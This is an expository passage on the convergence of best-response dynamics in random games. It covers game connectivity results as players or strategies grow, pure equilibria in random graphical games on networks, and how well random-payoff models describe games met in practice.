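*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) explains why best-response dynamics works so well when players move in random order. It calls a game connected if best-response paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity, which requires a path to at least one. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially as players are added, if the number of strategies stays small relative to the number of players.

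1. In a game with 30 players and two strategies each, about 15 players are using their best response at a typical profile and about 15 could gain by switching. Many moves therefore lead into the profile and many lead out.
2. With so many moves in both directions, the typical profiles can almost certainly all reach one another.
3. An unusual profile that is not an equilibrium has at least one move out, and a few moves later play almost certainly meets a typical profile.
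4. A pure equilibrium is a best response for every player, so moves lead into it from at least one profile per player. Tracing these moves backwards soon meets typical profiles too.

Most of these games also contain many best-response loops. If we fix the choices of all but two players, the remaining two-by-two game is matching pennies, which has such a loop, with probability 1/8. A game with ten players and two strategies each contains 1,280 of these two-by-two games with no edge in common, so the chance that none of them is a loop is below $10^{-74}$. Potential games are therefore extremely rare among random games, but in almost every random game with a pure equilibrium, players can still reach it.

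This qualifies one of Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's impossibility results for uncoupled dynamics. If players know only their own payoffs and the last profile, no rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Suppose only one player, Ana, can gain by moving at some profile. The others must stay put, because they cannot distinguish this game from one where Ana cannot gain either and the profile is an equilibrium, which they must not leave. A loop where only one player can gain at each profile therefore traps any such rule.

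Johnston and colleagues point out that these loops are rare in games with many players. A simple rule, in which each player independently either best-responds or keeps their current strategy at each step, converges in all but an exponentially small share of the games that have a pure equilibrium. However, they expect convergence to take exponentially long.

### Many strategies per player

*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of players and lets the number of strategies grow. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected tends to 100% for two players, about 1.3% for three and about 0.002% for four.

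The difference appears when we work backwards from an equilibrium. For each player, there is a line of $m-1$ profiles from which that player moves directly to the equilibrium. Each profile on the line is a best response for each of the other $n-1$ players with probability $1/m$, in which case another line of profiles leads into it. One line therefore produces about $n-1$ further lines on average.

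With two players, each line is replaced by one line on average, and a random process with that average always dies out, so only a tiny fraction of profiles lead to the equilibrium. With three players the average is two. The process starting from one line then dies out with probability about 0.203, the smaller solution of $x = e^{2(x-1)}$. The equilibrium is cut off from most profiles only if the processes from all three starting lines die out, which has probability $0.203^3 \approx 0.0084$. Games with a pure equilibrium have 1.58 of them on average, and multiplying 0.0084 by 1.58 gives the figure of 1.3%.

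As the number of players grows, the connected share tends to 100% however many strategies each player has.

### Random payoffs on a network

In the models above, every player affects every other player. Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011), in *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games*, study graphical games with two strategies per player and independent random payoffs. The expected number of pure equilibria is again exactly 1 on any network, but the probability that one exists varies widely between networks.

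For large random networks of $n$ players, the chance that a pure Nash equilibrium exists is close to 63% if players have more than about $2\ln n$ neighbours on average. It is close to zero if the average is below about $0.5\ln n$, unless there are hardly any links. For 1,000 players, these thresholds are 13.8 and 3.5 neighbours. The chance between the two thresholds is an open question.

Best-response dynamics usually fails to converge on large sparse networks because one pair of neighbours can rule out a pure equilibrium. This happens when the two play matching pennies with each other whatever everyone else does. In a ring, any given pair of neighbours does this with probability 1/128. A ring of 1,000 players contains 500 non-overlapping pairs, so at most about 2% of such rings have a pure equilibrium. The average number of pure equilibria over all such rings is still 1, so the rings that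 have any must have at least 50 on average.

These are not random polymatrix games, because with two or more neighbours the payoffs are generally not sums over pairs. The results on connected games don't cover polymatrix games either, because polymatrix games are too rare among all games. In a polymatrix game where each player has two strategies, a player's best response is a weighted vote of the others' choices. Of the best-response patterns for three players, 67% have this form, compared with 2.7% for four players, and the share tends to zero as players are added.

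The smoothed analysis of network coordination games, described earlier, studies polymatrix games with random payoffs, but only with coordination edges, so best-response dynamics always stops. If we instead draw every payoff in every edge game independently, the expected number of pure equilibria is still 1, because at any given profile each of a player's strategies is equally likely to have the highest total payoff. In a ring with two strategies per player, any two given neighbours have at least a 1/288 chance of playing matching pennies whatever the others do, which rules out a pure equilibrium. Therefore, at most 18% of such rings with 1,000 players, and 3% of those with 2,000, have a pure equilibrium.

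### Games met in practice

These percentages give every pattern of best responses equal weight, but real games do not arise that way. In Apt's example of drivers between Katowice and Gliwice, a road's delay is the same for everyone on it and rises with traffic. If payoffs were independent, one driver switching roads would change every other driver's delays at random. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that potential games are very rare under their count, even though such games are the right model for congestion. They defend equal weights by arguing that nobody knows in advance which structures should get more.

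The results also leave out games with ties, which are common when players move in sequence.

The assumption that payoffs are independent matters most with two players. When each has 100 strategies, best-response dynamics converges 17% of the time if payoffs are independent, always if the players have common interests, and almost never if the game is zero-sum. The frequency of convergence in random games is therefore a poor estimate for a particular market or network unless the random payoffs are related in the same way as its players' payoffs. The results for many players are better evidence about mechanisms, such as how a fixed order of moves keeps play in a loop that a random order would leave.
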